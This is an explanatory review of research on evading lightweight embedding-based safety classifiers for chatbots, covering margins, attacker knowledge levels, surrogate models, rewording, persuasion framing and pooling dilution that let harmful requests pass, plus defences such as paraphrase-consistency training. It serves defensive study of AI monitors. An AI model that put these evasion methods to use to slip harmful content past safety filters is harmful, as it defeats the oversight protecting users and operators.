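# How attackers evade lightweight embedding-based content classifiers

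## How an embedding-based content classifier works and what counts as evasion

An embedding-based content classifier sorts text or images into harmful and harmless. First, a large pretrained network, the encoder, turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Then a much smaller model, the head, uses the embedding to classify the input. Developers train only the head, on labelled examples, and leave the encoder frozen (unchanged). They put these classifiers in front of chatbots and on social platforms to catch requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a language model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker inserts into text a model will process).

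The obvious way to evade a lightweight embedding-based classifier is to keep changing harmful content until its embedding falls on the harmless side of the classifier's decision boundary. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) date the study of evasion attacks to at least 2008, when people used machine learning to rewrite e-mails until they passed a simple statistical spam filter.

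### From text to score

A tokenizer cuts a message such as "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder, nearly always a transformer network, computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, so "apple" gets one vector in a recipe and another in a story about computer makers. A pooling step then merges the token vectors into a single embedding z. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) lists three ways to do this: keep only the vector of a special summary token, take the largest value in each coordinate, or take the average. The small free encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 returns 384 numbers and OpenAI's commercial text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536, regardless of the text's length.

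The simplest head is logistic regression, which computes a score

s = σ(w·z + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of the embedding and b is a constant. The sum w·z + b, called the logit, can be any number, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The filter flags the message when s reaches a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, it flags the message exactly when the logit is zero or more. On MiniLM embeddings, the head has 385 parameters. *Rapid Response* (2024) uses this combination as a jailbreak filter, fitted to 6,000 harmless queries and 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and generated variants of them.

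Classifiers that handle images work the same way. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a filter for image-and-text pairs built on CLIP, a network that learned to embed both images and text by training on captioned pictures. CLIP stays frozen. A network with two hidden layers takes the combined vector, and a sigmoid and a threshold turn its output into a decision, as above.

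### The margin

A toy filter with two-coordinate embeddings shows what an attacker has to achieve. Let w = (3, 4) and b = −2. A harmful message with the embedding z = (0.8, 0.6) has a logit of 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 − 2 = 2.8 and a score of σ(2.8) ≈ 0.94, so the filter flags it.

The decision boundary is the line where the logit equals zero, 3x + 4y = 2. The margin is the distance from the embedding to that line, which equals the logit divided by the length of w. Here the length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the margin is 2.8/5 = 0.56. A very confident score doesn't by itself show that the margin is wide, because doubling both w and b doubles the logit to 5.6 and raises the score to 0.996 without changing the line or the margin.

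The shortest path to the line is in the direction opposite to w. The shift is −(2.8/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.336, −0.448), which has length 0.56 and moves the embedding to (0.464, 0.152), where the logit is 1.392 + 0.608 − 2 = 0. If the shift is slightly longer, the classifier passes the message. Other directions require a longer shift. An attacker who could change only the first coordinate would have to lower it by 2.8/3, or about 0.93.

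Raising the threshold also shrinks the margin, even if the encoder and weights stay the same. If an operator raises τ from 0.5 to 0.9 to reduce false alarms, the logit at which the filter flags a message rises from 0 to about 2.2. The same message then has a margin of (2.8 − 2.2)/5, or roughly 0.12, which is almost four fifths smaller than before.

Many pipelines scale every embedding to length 1 before passing it to the head. The toy message already has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but the shifted point (0.464, 0.152) has length 0.49, so it cannot be a normalised embedding. Scaling it to length 1 gives about (0.950, 0.311), with a logit of 2.1, and the filter flags it again. Because normalisation preserves only an embedding's direction, the attacker has to rotate the embedding by 50 degrees, to the nearest point where the unit circle meets the line, about (0.973, −0.230). The straight-line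 distance to that point is 0.85. The figure of 0.56 is still a valid minimum, because no shorter shift can reach the line, but it understates how far a normalised embedding has to move.

Two things complicate this in real filters. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, has no single w and its boundary is stepped, so finding the nearest point on it takes a search instead of one division. The larger complication is that attackers edit text, not embeddings. The margin measures how far the embedding must move, but the encoder determines how far and in what direction a given rewording moves it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) points out that a shifted embedding need not correspond to any text, let alone text with the same meaning.

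### Why developers freeze the encoder

Labelled jailbreaks are scarce. Galinkin and Sablotny of Nvidia merged three collections and got 17,085 prompts, of which only 1,580 were known jailbreaks. One of the encoders they tried derives from a language model with 7 billion parameters. Tuning the whole encoder on so few jailbreaks could make it memorise them, and training only a small head makes this much less likely.

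A frozen encoder also lets a platform embed each message once and use that embedding in separate heads for spam, threats and self-harm. When attackers change their habits, the operator retrains only the affected head. Galinkin and Sablotny give this as a main advantage of their random forest over transformer detectors, which need retraining as a whole. Liu and colleagues put a small network on the frozen encoder jina-embeddings-v3 and measured almost no slowdown when they placed the detector inside a working software agent.

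Using a general encoder has two drawbacks. Developers train these encoders for search and similarity, which doesn't teach them to place a harmful request far from an innocent question on the same topic. Many popular encoders are also free to download, so an attacker can get an exact copy of the largest part of the filter.

### Two detectors of prompt injection

Ayub and Majumdar (2024) believed their paper, *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, was the first to study this design for catching malicious prompts. They merged six public datasets into 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, and embedded each one with three different encoders. They trained three heads on four fifths of the data: logistic regression, a random forest, and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. They compared the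 heads by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With OpenAI's embeddings, the random forest reached 0.764, XGBoost 0.726 and logistic regression 0.637. Plots of the embeddings showed no clean gap between the classes, which fits the low score of logistic regression, since it can only draw a linear boundary.

The paper also reports a precision (the share of flagged items that deserved it) and a recall (the share of target items found) of 0.87 each, but these figures make the detector look better than it is. In the same comparison, a rival model with an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, has a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.988. A model gets such numbers by passing nearly everything in a test set that is 76.5% benign, if benign is the target class. The random forest's precision and recall almost exactly match averages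 over both classes, weighted by size, provided its AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no outputs and not from scores. On that reading, the detector caught about 56% of malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of benign ones. That makes it useful as one layer among several, but it catches far fewer malicious prompts than the reported recall of 0.87 suggests.

Two years later, Alamsabi, Tchuindjang and Brohi (2026) reported much higher results in *Embedding-Based Detection of Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models*. They applied the design to indirect injections, where the hostile instruction is in a web page or e-mail that a model reads on a user's behalf. They joined the outside text and the user's request into one string, embedded it with the same OpenAI encoder and passed the embedding to XGBoost. On a held-out fifth of 70,000 examples, the classifier reached 97.7% accuracy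 and an AUROC of 0.997.

Those figures warrant some caution because all 35,000 malicious examples come from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini generated all 35,000 benign ones. A head could do very well on this test by telling BIPIA's style from GPT-4o-mini's, without learning much about injections. The speed figure of 0.001 milliseconds per sample covers only the head and excludes the call to OpenAI's encoder, which surely takes most of the time. Alamsabi and colleagues did not test evasion, but they name paraphrasing and formatting changes as things to try next.

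### Designs that resemble it

Zheng and colleagues kept the two-part layout but also trained the encoder. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, to move safe and unsafe prompts apart in the embedding space, then trained a small classifier on the resulting embeddings. The system has 67 million parameters in total and reached 88.83% accuracy on Nvidia's AEGIS safety dataset. Fine-tuning makes the encoder better suited to this task than a general encoder, but less useful for other tasks.

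A guard model is a full language model fine-tuned to judge whether content is harmful. Zheng and colleagues compared their filter with one of these, Meta's Llama Guard, which has 7 billion parameters. They report a response time of about 0.05 seconds for their filter and over 140 seconds for a fine-tuned Llama Guard on a single rented GPU. The filter is clearly faster, but Llama Guard took about 2,800 times as long while being only roughly 100 times larger, so something besides size must have slowed it down.

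An activation probe has a head as small as any described so far, but no separate encoder. It reads internal activations that the protected language model already computes. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) fits logistic regression to the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message. The operator needs a new probe for each new model and access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial services do not have. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons. It trains embedding heads and activation probes on the same examples and scores a guard model alongside them.

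### What counts as evasion

An attacker evades a content filter when the classifier passes altered content that is still harmful. Softening a threat until nobody could take it as one isn't evasion, because the filter is right to pass it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes evasion as changing an input to a deployed model so that it stays similar to the original but the model's prediction changes to what the attacker wants. Similarity is the wrong test for content filters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about malware, where the altered program may look quite different as long as it still does its damage and the detector misses it.

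The second condition is awkward to check for text. With images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, and a small enough limit more or less guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no equivalent limit, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so someone has to judge each altered text. An experiment that skips this step and counts every rewording that gets past the classifier as an evasion will overstate how well the attack works. Liu and colleagues avoid having to judge the text by testing injections on a working agent and counting a success only when the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

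Evasion also differs from jailbreaking, which targets the language model rather than the filter in front of it. A prompt that has to get past both must evade the filter and jailbreak the model at the same time.

The difficulty of evading a classifier depends on what the attacker knows about it. Four levels of knowledge cover most published experiments, and the toy filter illustrates how these levels differ.

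| The attacker has | What this allows against the toy filter | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: encoder, head and threshold | Calculating the shift (−0.336, −0.448) and checking any edit against it | White-box |
| The encoder only | Measuring how far an edit moves the embedding, with no view of where the boundary lies | Gray-box |
| Scores | Seeing 0.94 drop to 0.90 and learning that an edit helped | Black-box |
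| Decisions only | Seeing "flagged" both times, until some edit crosses the line | Black-box |

These levels can overlap. An attacker may have the encoder and also receive scores, which is far more useful than either alone. NIST lists knowledge of the feature representation as a common gray-box assumption, and it is realistic for this kind of filter because so many developers build on the same few public encoders. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the target and no knowledge of it.

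Attackers who lack knowledge of the target classifier can also train a surrogate model on labels the target has assigned, as *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that attackers can prepare inputs against the surrogate and then check whether they also fool the target.

This is partly why Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The weights of a head meet the first condition, since retraining takes little compute, but they meet the second poorly, because every output of the filter reveals a little about its boundary.

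### Measuring evasion

Suppose a filter flags 950 of 1,000 harmful messages, and an attacker then alters 380 of those 950 so that they get past it with the harm intact. The attack success rate is 380/950, or 40%. Robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains on altered inputs, is 570/1,000, or 57%, because it also counts the 50 messages the filter initially missed as errors. The two figures add up to 100% only if the filter made no mistakes before the attack, as *RobustBlack* (2024) explains. Papers differ on whether to include the initial misses in the success rate, so their figures may not be comparable. Robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

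AUROC measures how well a filter ranks inputs across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. A filter that scores 2% of harmless messages above every harmful one and the other 98% below has an AUROC of 0.98. If the operator can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless messages, the threshold has to sit among those top-scoring harmless messages, and the filter catches nothing. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, warn of a milder and more common version of this problem, in which a detector ranks attacks well on average but many of them score below the threshold a cautious operator needs.

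Limits as strict as 1% are reasonable because harmless messages usually far outnumber harmful ones. On a service with a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged) of 1% means 9,990 wrongly flagged messages, about ten for every harmful one. The most useful single measure is therefore recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmful content the filter catches when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of harmless inputs. Mishra and colleagues fix that share at the rate at which the protected language model itself refuses harmless prompts, so that no detector can look better merely by flagging more.

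Test-set accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier catches harmful content, partly because such content is rare. Galinkin and Sablotny tested their best random forest on ToxicChat, a set of 10,164 user prompts, 226 of them labeled as jailbreaks. It missed 81% of the jailbreaks and flagged 0.24% of the other prompts, which works out to about 98.0% accuracy by those labels. A filter that never flags anything would score 97.8%. On another collection, JailbreakHub, the same detector missed only 4% of jailbreaks, but JailbreakHub and most of the detector's training data come from the same group of researchers, which probably explains much of the gap.

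Fomin measured this kind of score inflation directly, on activation probes. A probe trained on a mixture of 18 datasets had an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the pooled AUROC dropped to 0.912. Several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. Embedding heads trained on similar mixtures risk learning the same shortcut. That risk is about as high as it can be with the dataset of Alamsabi and colleagues, which has one source for each class.

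In the tests described so far, nobody has tried to fool the detector. An attacker searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Accuracy also doesn't measure the margin. Suppose two filters each flag all 100 harmful messages in a test set, but every message lies 0.05 from the first filter's boundary and 0.5 from the second's. Both filters have the same accuracy on those messages, but an attacker who can shift embeddings by 0.1 in any direction can get all 100 past the first filter and none past the second.

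Liu and colleagues tested their detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language-model agent carries out tasks while exposed to text planted to divert it. Their detector and a competing filter, PIGuard, each cut the success rate of a fixed, known attack text to 0.0%. Attacks that adapted to each defence by trial and error raised the rate to 8.0% for their detector and 26.7% for PIGuard, compared with 52.5% with no defence. In their threat model, the attacker can observe how the defended agent behaves but can't see the detector or its threshold.

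## Rewording: cheap and costly detectors tested on the same prompts

Rewording is the simplest kind of evasion, and it takes no knowledge of the filter's weights. Mishra and colleagues measured how often it works by giving the same reworded prompts to embedding-based classifiers, a word-count classifier, activation probes and a guard model. All the detectors did much worse on these prompts than on familiar ones, and the guard model beat the better embedding-based classifier by less than five percentage points.

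### The prompts and the detectors

The test set has 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless. Each keeps the original request's label, but its new wording makes it look like one from the other class.

| Group | Label | Prompts | What the rewording does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | Harmful | 662 | Uses question form, slang, technical terms, dialect or misspellings |
| Persuasion framing | Harmful | 750 | Wraps the request in an argument that makes it sound legitimate |
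| Jailbreak wrapping | Harmful | 300 | Adds tactics taken from known jailbreaks |
| Jailbreak wrapping | Harmless | 300 | Puts the same kind of wrapping around an innocent request |
| Alarming wording | Harmless | 236 | Makes one or two words sound violent or criminal |

The first four groups come from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak. Mishra and colleagues made the alarming group themselves, using one Claude model to rewrite ordinary instructions and another to check that each was still the same harmless request. One rewritten request was for a three-step plan to "assassinate procrastination".

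The two embedding-based classifiers share a frozen encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, a free general-purpose model for comparing sentences. One has a logistic regression head and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Both heads were trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples from public benchmarks. About four fifths of the harmless examples came from collections that test whether models refuse too much, so the training data included many innocent requests that sound dangerous.

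Three other kinds of detector were trained on the same examples. A TF-IDF classifier counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to the rarer ones and fits logistic regression to the weighted counts. Activation probes, again with a linear or a small-network head, classify the activations at the last token of the user's request in each of fifteen open language models. Latent Guard, a published monitor, uses activations from the same position but only checks whether they point more towards the average harmful example or the average harmless one. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, was tested as Meta released it, with no training on these examples.

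The detectors performed almost equally well on 600 held-out prompts from the training sources. AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 for TF-IDF, 0.98 to 0.99 for the embedding-based classifiers, at least 0.998 for the activation monitors and 1.000 for Llama Guard 3.

### What the detectors caught

Each detector's threshold was matched to the language model's refusal rate on harmless prompts, as described in the previous section. The median model refused 4.5% of the 536 harmless prompts, or about 24, and the rates ranged from 1.3% to 15.5%. The figures below are medians over the fifteen models.

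| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Embeddings, small network | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Small-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The language model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The embedding-based classifiers missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts. They caught roughly as many as the language model would have refused without a filter. This comparison slightly overstates the classifiers' relative performance, because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. When they had a sample of 135 supposed answers to harmful prompts checked, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in unusual words, so the models were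 safer than the 32.1% figure suggests.

Llama Guard 3 has the same AUROC as the small network on embeddings, but at the strict thresholds that operators use, it catches 4.6 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, or about 80 of 1,712. The advantage is real but small for a model so much larger and slower. Each threshold is set by only about 24 false alarms, so gaps of two or three points between detectors are little evidence that one is better.

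Jev, a commercial model that also receives only the text, reached an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 67%. The text therefore contains enough information to do much better, and vagueness introduced by rewording can't be the main reason for the misses. Jev answers a yes-or-no question about the prompt with a probability. Its developer, TypeSafe, has not disclosed its size or training data, so we can't tell how large a model or how much training data such accuracy requires.

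The test is harsh in that the harmless prompts, which an attacker would not control, are also misleading and push the threshold up. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds on plain harmless prompts, with a median false-alarm rate of 1%. The linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasion-framed prompts that the models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of them. A service whose users rarely write odd but innocent prompts could accept those false alarms and catch more harmful prompts than the table shows.

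A detector calibrated on ordinary traffic can still miss harmful requests that have been reworded. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Karne had 647 harmful requests written at three levels of directness, and human annotators confirmed on a sample that the intent stayed the same. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect ones. The indirect wording also worked better on the language model behind the filter, Gemma 4 31B, which answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect.

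### Why rewording works

Training favours any feature that separates the two sets of examples, even if it is unrelated to harm. Suppose that in the toy filter from the previous section, with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the first coordinate tracks blunt phrasing and the second tracks dangerous subject matter. If the harmful training examples are mostly blunt, the head will put weight on both. The harmful message at (0.8, 0.6) has a logit of 2.8. If a politer wording lowers only the first coordinate, by 1, the embedding moves to (−0.2, 0.6) and the logit becomes −0.6 + 2.4 − 2 = −0.2. The filter then passes the message, although its subject is unchanged.

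In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on activation probes. They first showed that a simple word-count classifier did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually with over 95% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these sanitised prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes were mostly responding to phrasing.

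Changing the classifier head made little difference. Wang and colleagues tried a support vector machine, logistic regression and a small network, and all three scored about 23% to 30% on sanitised prompts. Their harmless training examples were ordinary instructions and questions, so any of the heads could tell them from harmful prompts by phrasing alone.

These detectors were probes, but the result probably carries over to embedding heads, because the linear probe and logistic regression on embeddings differed by only 0.015 in AUROC when Mishra and colleagues trained them on the same examples. Embedding heads do use more than vocabulary, since they beat TF-IDF by 9 to 11 points in harmful prompts caught, but what they add isn't enough to withstand rewording.

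Guard models also learn surface features. Karne calculated the average change in activations from indirect to blunt versions of the same requests in one guard model, Qwen3Guard. Adding that change to the activations for indirect requests, without altering the text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A shift computed entirely from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing only the apparent bluntness changed the verdicts, but it comes from a single guard model and one way of defining the shift. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models also treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, and links this related shortcut to an imbalance in their training data.

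A detector that relies on subject matter instead of phrasing can flag many harmless requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it. Probes in five language models had an AUROC above 0.99 on broad test data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch reworded attacks is likely to block many people with a legitimate interest in the same subject.

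### Persuasion framing

The language models refused a median of 65% of the harmful prompts with surface rewording but only 5% of those with a persuasive argument around them. Persuasion framing was also the one clear case where the embedding-based classifiers did worse than probes. The linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class ranked framed requests about as well as the plain originals. Logistic regression on embeddings did not, and its AUROC on framed prompts was 0.11 lower than the probe's. The probe scored higher in all fifteen language models.

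Pooling may explain this, although Mishra and colleagues did not test it. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 averages its token vectors, so with a linear head, the prompt's logit is the average of its tokens' logits. Suppose a request has 10 tokens with an average logit of 3, and the argument around it adds 30 tokens with an average logit of −1.5. The whole prompt's logit is (10 × 3 − 30 × 1.5)/40 = −0.375, so the filter passes it. In a real encoder, each token's vector also depends on its neighbours and the encoder rescales the result, but this simplified example shows how harmless text can dilute a harmful request. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes something similar in a small safety classifier, which missed harmful requests inside long fictional narratives.

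An activation probe reads one token at the end of the request instead of averaging, and the language model can build that token's vector mainly from the parts of the prompt that matter for its reply. The probe still needs a well-trained head to pick out the useful information. Latent Guard reads the same position, yet framing lowered its AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the language model, even with 2,000 examples per class.

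The probe loses almost all of its advantage on framed prompts in the pooled results, where it catches about as many harmful prompts as logistic regression on embeddings. Its false alarms seem to explain this. When its threshold was set using only harmless prompts that sound alarming, the probe caught far more harmful prompts than the models refused, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak text. Training made it less sensitive to violent words and more sensitive to elaborate wrappers. An operator who expects persuasive attacks and few innocent role-playing prompts might still prefer the probe, if the language model's activations are available.

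Framing affects Llama Guard 3 differently. Its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 for any kind of rewording, so framed requests still ranked above most plain harmless ones. Yet at its standard threshold, it flagged only 11% of framed requests whose plain versions it had flagged, because framing lowers all their scores together and most fall below the threshold. An operator can catch some of these requests by lowering the threshold, but this causes the false alarms described above.

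### Attackers who adapt their wording

Nobody tuned these 2,248 prompts against the detectors, so the catch rates in the table are best read as upper limits.

*Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) gives some idea of how much tuning paraphrases to a detector helps attackers. It tested five detectors of harmful image-generation prompts on paraphrases guided by each detector's predictions. On one of its three datasets, three of the five detectors failed to detect the harmful prompts even at the weaker of two attack strengths. The paper's own detector resisted the attacks best.

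Rewording can also weaken the attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence whose first stage compares prompts with a store of known jailbreaks. In one test, GPT-4o-mini swapped synonyms into 1,440 jailbreaks until the similarity score fell below the threshold or 20 rounds had passed. Of these, 232 (16.1%) got past the first stage, 48 also got past a second check, and only 20 (1.4%) made the target model misbehave. The original jailbreaks had succeeded 4.9% of the time. The synonym swaps seem to have removed some of what made the jailbreaks work.

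That result is less reassuring for a filter that looks for plainly harmful requests, because a jailbreak often depends on particular phrasing, while a request for dangerous information can be completely reworded and still be understood. Karne's indirect requests worked better on the language model than the blunt ones. *GuardrailAgent* also adapted its prompts only to the similarity score. An attacker who checked every candidate against the target model as well would discard the ones that had stopped working.

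### Training a guard model to ignore wording

A detector that gives different verdicts on reworded versions of the same content can be trained on paraphrases and penalised for disagreeing with itself. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with six guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They tested the guard models on a language model's responses rather than users' requests, but the problem is the same.

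The study measured the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. The rate was between 36% and 75% for responses that the guard models had confidently called unsafe, and below 1% for those they had confidently called safe. Rewording was therefore far more likely to change a verdict from unsafe to safe, as an attacker would want, than from safe to unsafe.

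The label flip rate grows with the number of paraphrases, because an original counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes the verdict. If each of 10 paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, about 65% of the originals would flip. The rate is therefore a suitable measure of the risk from an attacker who can make many attempts, but it overstates the risk from one casual rewording. Some of the groups also seem to have been small. A rate of 35.71%, for instance, would result from 5 flips among 14 responses.

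For training, Pinneri and Louizos take a set of n paraphrases, let the guard model give each a probability pᵢ of being safe, and choose one target p̂ for the whole set. They then minimise

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

The loss is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score. It needs no human labels, so the results depend on choosing a good target. Training on the mean, the obvious choice, pushed scores towards "safe". Label flip rates fell, partly because the models now labelled little as unsafe, and accuracy on the BeaverTails safety benchmark fell too.

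Their alternative, the skew-aware target, uses logits and adjusts to the skew of the scores, measured from the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ as (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂)/(Q₃ − Q₁). If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the skew is positive and the target moves down to about the 25th percentile. If a few look much less safe, the target moves up to about the 75th. For a roughly symmetric spread, it sits near the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

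Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response have safety logits of −2, −1.5, −1, 1 and 3. The quartiles are −1.5, −1 and 1, so the skew is (1 − 1.5 + 2)/2.5 = 0.6. The target is −1.5, which is a safety probability of 0.18. The mean of the five probabilities is 0.45, close to the decision boundary. Training towards 0.18 moves the two paraphrases that had passed as safe well onto the unsafe side.

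With this target, the average label flip rate across three confidence ranges fell by about 58%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 2.5% on average. The improvement partly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legalese, mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. The average flip rate over the six models fell from 48% to 23% for responses confidently called unsafe, but it rose in three of the six for responses confidently called safe.

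The 58% figure overstates the gain. An operator acts on a single threshold, and at a threshold of 0.5 the average label flip rate for responses first judged unsafe fell from 68% to 45%, a reduction of about a third. Averages over confidence ranges can fall without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number and so cannot move a score across 0.5. It cut the smaller ShieldGemma's average from 35% to 1% by moving responses between ranges.

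The paraphrases are another weak point. One small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote them and judged whether they kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the required similarity. Counting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the true matches. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction. Some recorded flips may therefore be correct responses to a change in meaning, and training the guard model to avoid them would teach it to overlook real differences.

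Training without labels can also make a guard model consistently wrong. If the model already passes most paraphrases of a harmful text as safe and flags the rest, the flagged few are outliers relative to the skew-aware target, and training teaches the model to pass them too. At the 0.5 threshold, label flips among responses first judged safe became more common in five of the six models. Pinneri and Louizos present the method as protection against natural variation in wording and leave deliberate attacks to future work.

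In a repair that keeps the labels, Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels of directness. Among indirect harmful requests that the language model answers, the share the guard model caught rose from 24% to 98%. But the guard model also learned to associate indirect wording with harm, and it flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1%, and the guard model still caught 89% of those indirect harmful requests.

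Karne also tried the usual fix for false alarms, which is to add harmless training requests that resemble harmful ones. This cut the catch rate to 4% when the harmful training requests appeared only in their original wording. Most of the added requests were phrased indirectly, so the guard model learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe. To avoid this, each style of wording has to appear in both the harmful and harmless examples.

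### When only the head can change

Both repairs fine-tuned the guard model's internal layers, so they could change how it represents a sentence. An operator with a frozen encoder can change only the head. For a linear head with weights w, rewording a text from embedding z to z′ changes the logit by w·(z′ − z). Consistency training would push this change towards zero by making w closer to orthogonal to the directions in which rewording moves embeddings.

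In the toy filter, rewording moved the harmful message from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.2, 0.6). A new head with w = (0, 5) and b = −2 ignores the first coordinate, so it gives both versions a logit of 1 and flags both. The original message's margin drops from 0.56 with the old head to 1/5 = 0.2. The new head is immune to this kind of rewording but easier to evade by changing the second coordinate. It would also miss a harmful message at (0.9, 0.3), which the old head caught largely because the phrasing was blunt.

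No head can separate two texts that the encoder maps to the same point. If the encoder also maps a news report on the same subject to (−0.2, 0.6), any head must either flag both the report and the reworded request or pass both. Fine-tuning the encoder could map the two texts to different points.

The labels also have to stay in the training objective. A head with all its weights at zero gives every text the same score, so it is perfectly consistent but can't detect harm. The drift towards "safe" that Pinneri and Louizos saw with the mean target is a milder form of this failure. With thousands of paraphrases, the differences between embeddings could easily cover every direction, and then only the zero-weight head would satisfy the consistency loss exactly. An operator would have to compromise between consistency and catching harm.

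How well that compromise could work depends on what information the frozen features contain, and the evidence from activation probes is mixed. Schwarz retrained probes on matched pairs, so that topic no longer revealed the label, and the probes recovered the distinction in all three language models tested. The features already contained much of the necessary information, but the original training data had not made the probes use it.

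*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports weaker results on a harder task, in which a detector has to decide whether a scenario breaks a particular rule. When surface cues were balanced across the classes, every lightweight detector scored at or barely above chance. A probe refitted directly on the balanced data reached an AUROC of 0.670 at best. These results suggest that such detectors are limited on judgements that require combining two pieces of information, although recognising a reworded harmful request is usually a simpler task.

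Fomin tried to stop probes from relying on features that identify a prompt's source by projecting those features out and by reweighting the training examples. Neither method closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The directions that identify the source partly overlap with those that signal harm, so removing the source directions also weakens the harm signal.

A result from images is more encouraging. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) trained a small network on top of DINO, a frozen image encoder, to give similar outputs for original and altered pictures. On noisy images, a classifier using these outputs reached 86% accuracy, against 58% for the baseline. Adding noise to a picture is much simpler than rephrasing a sentence, but the experiment shows that a frozen encoder can retain information that an ordinary classifier fails to use.

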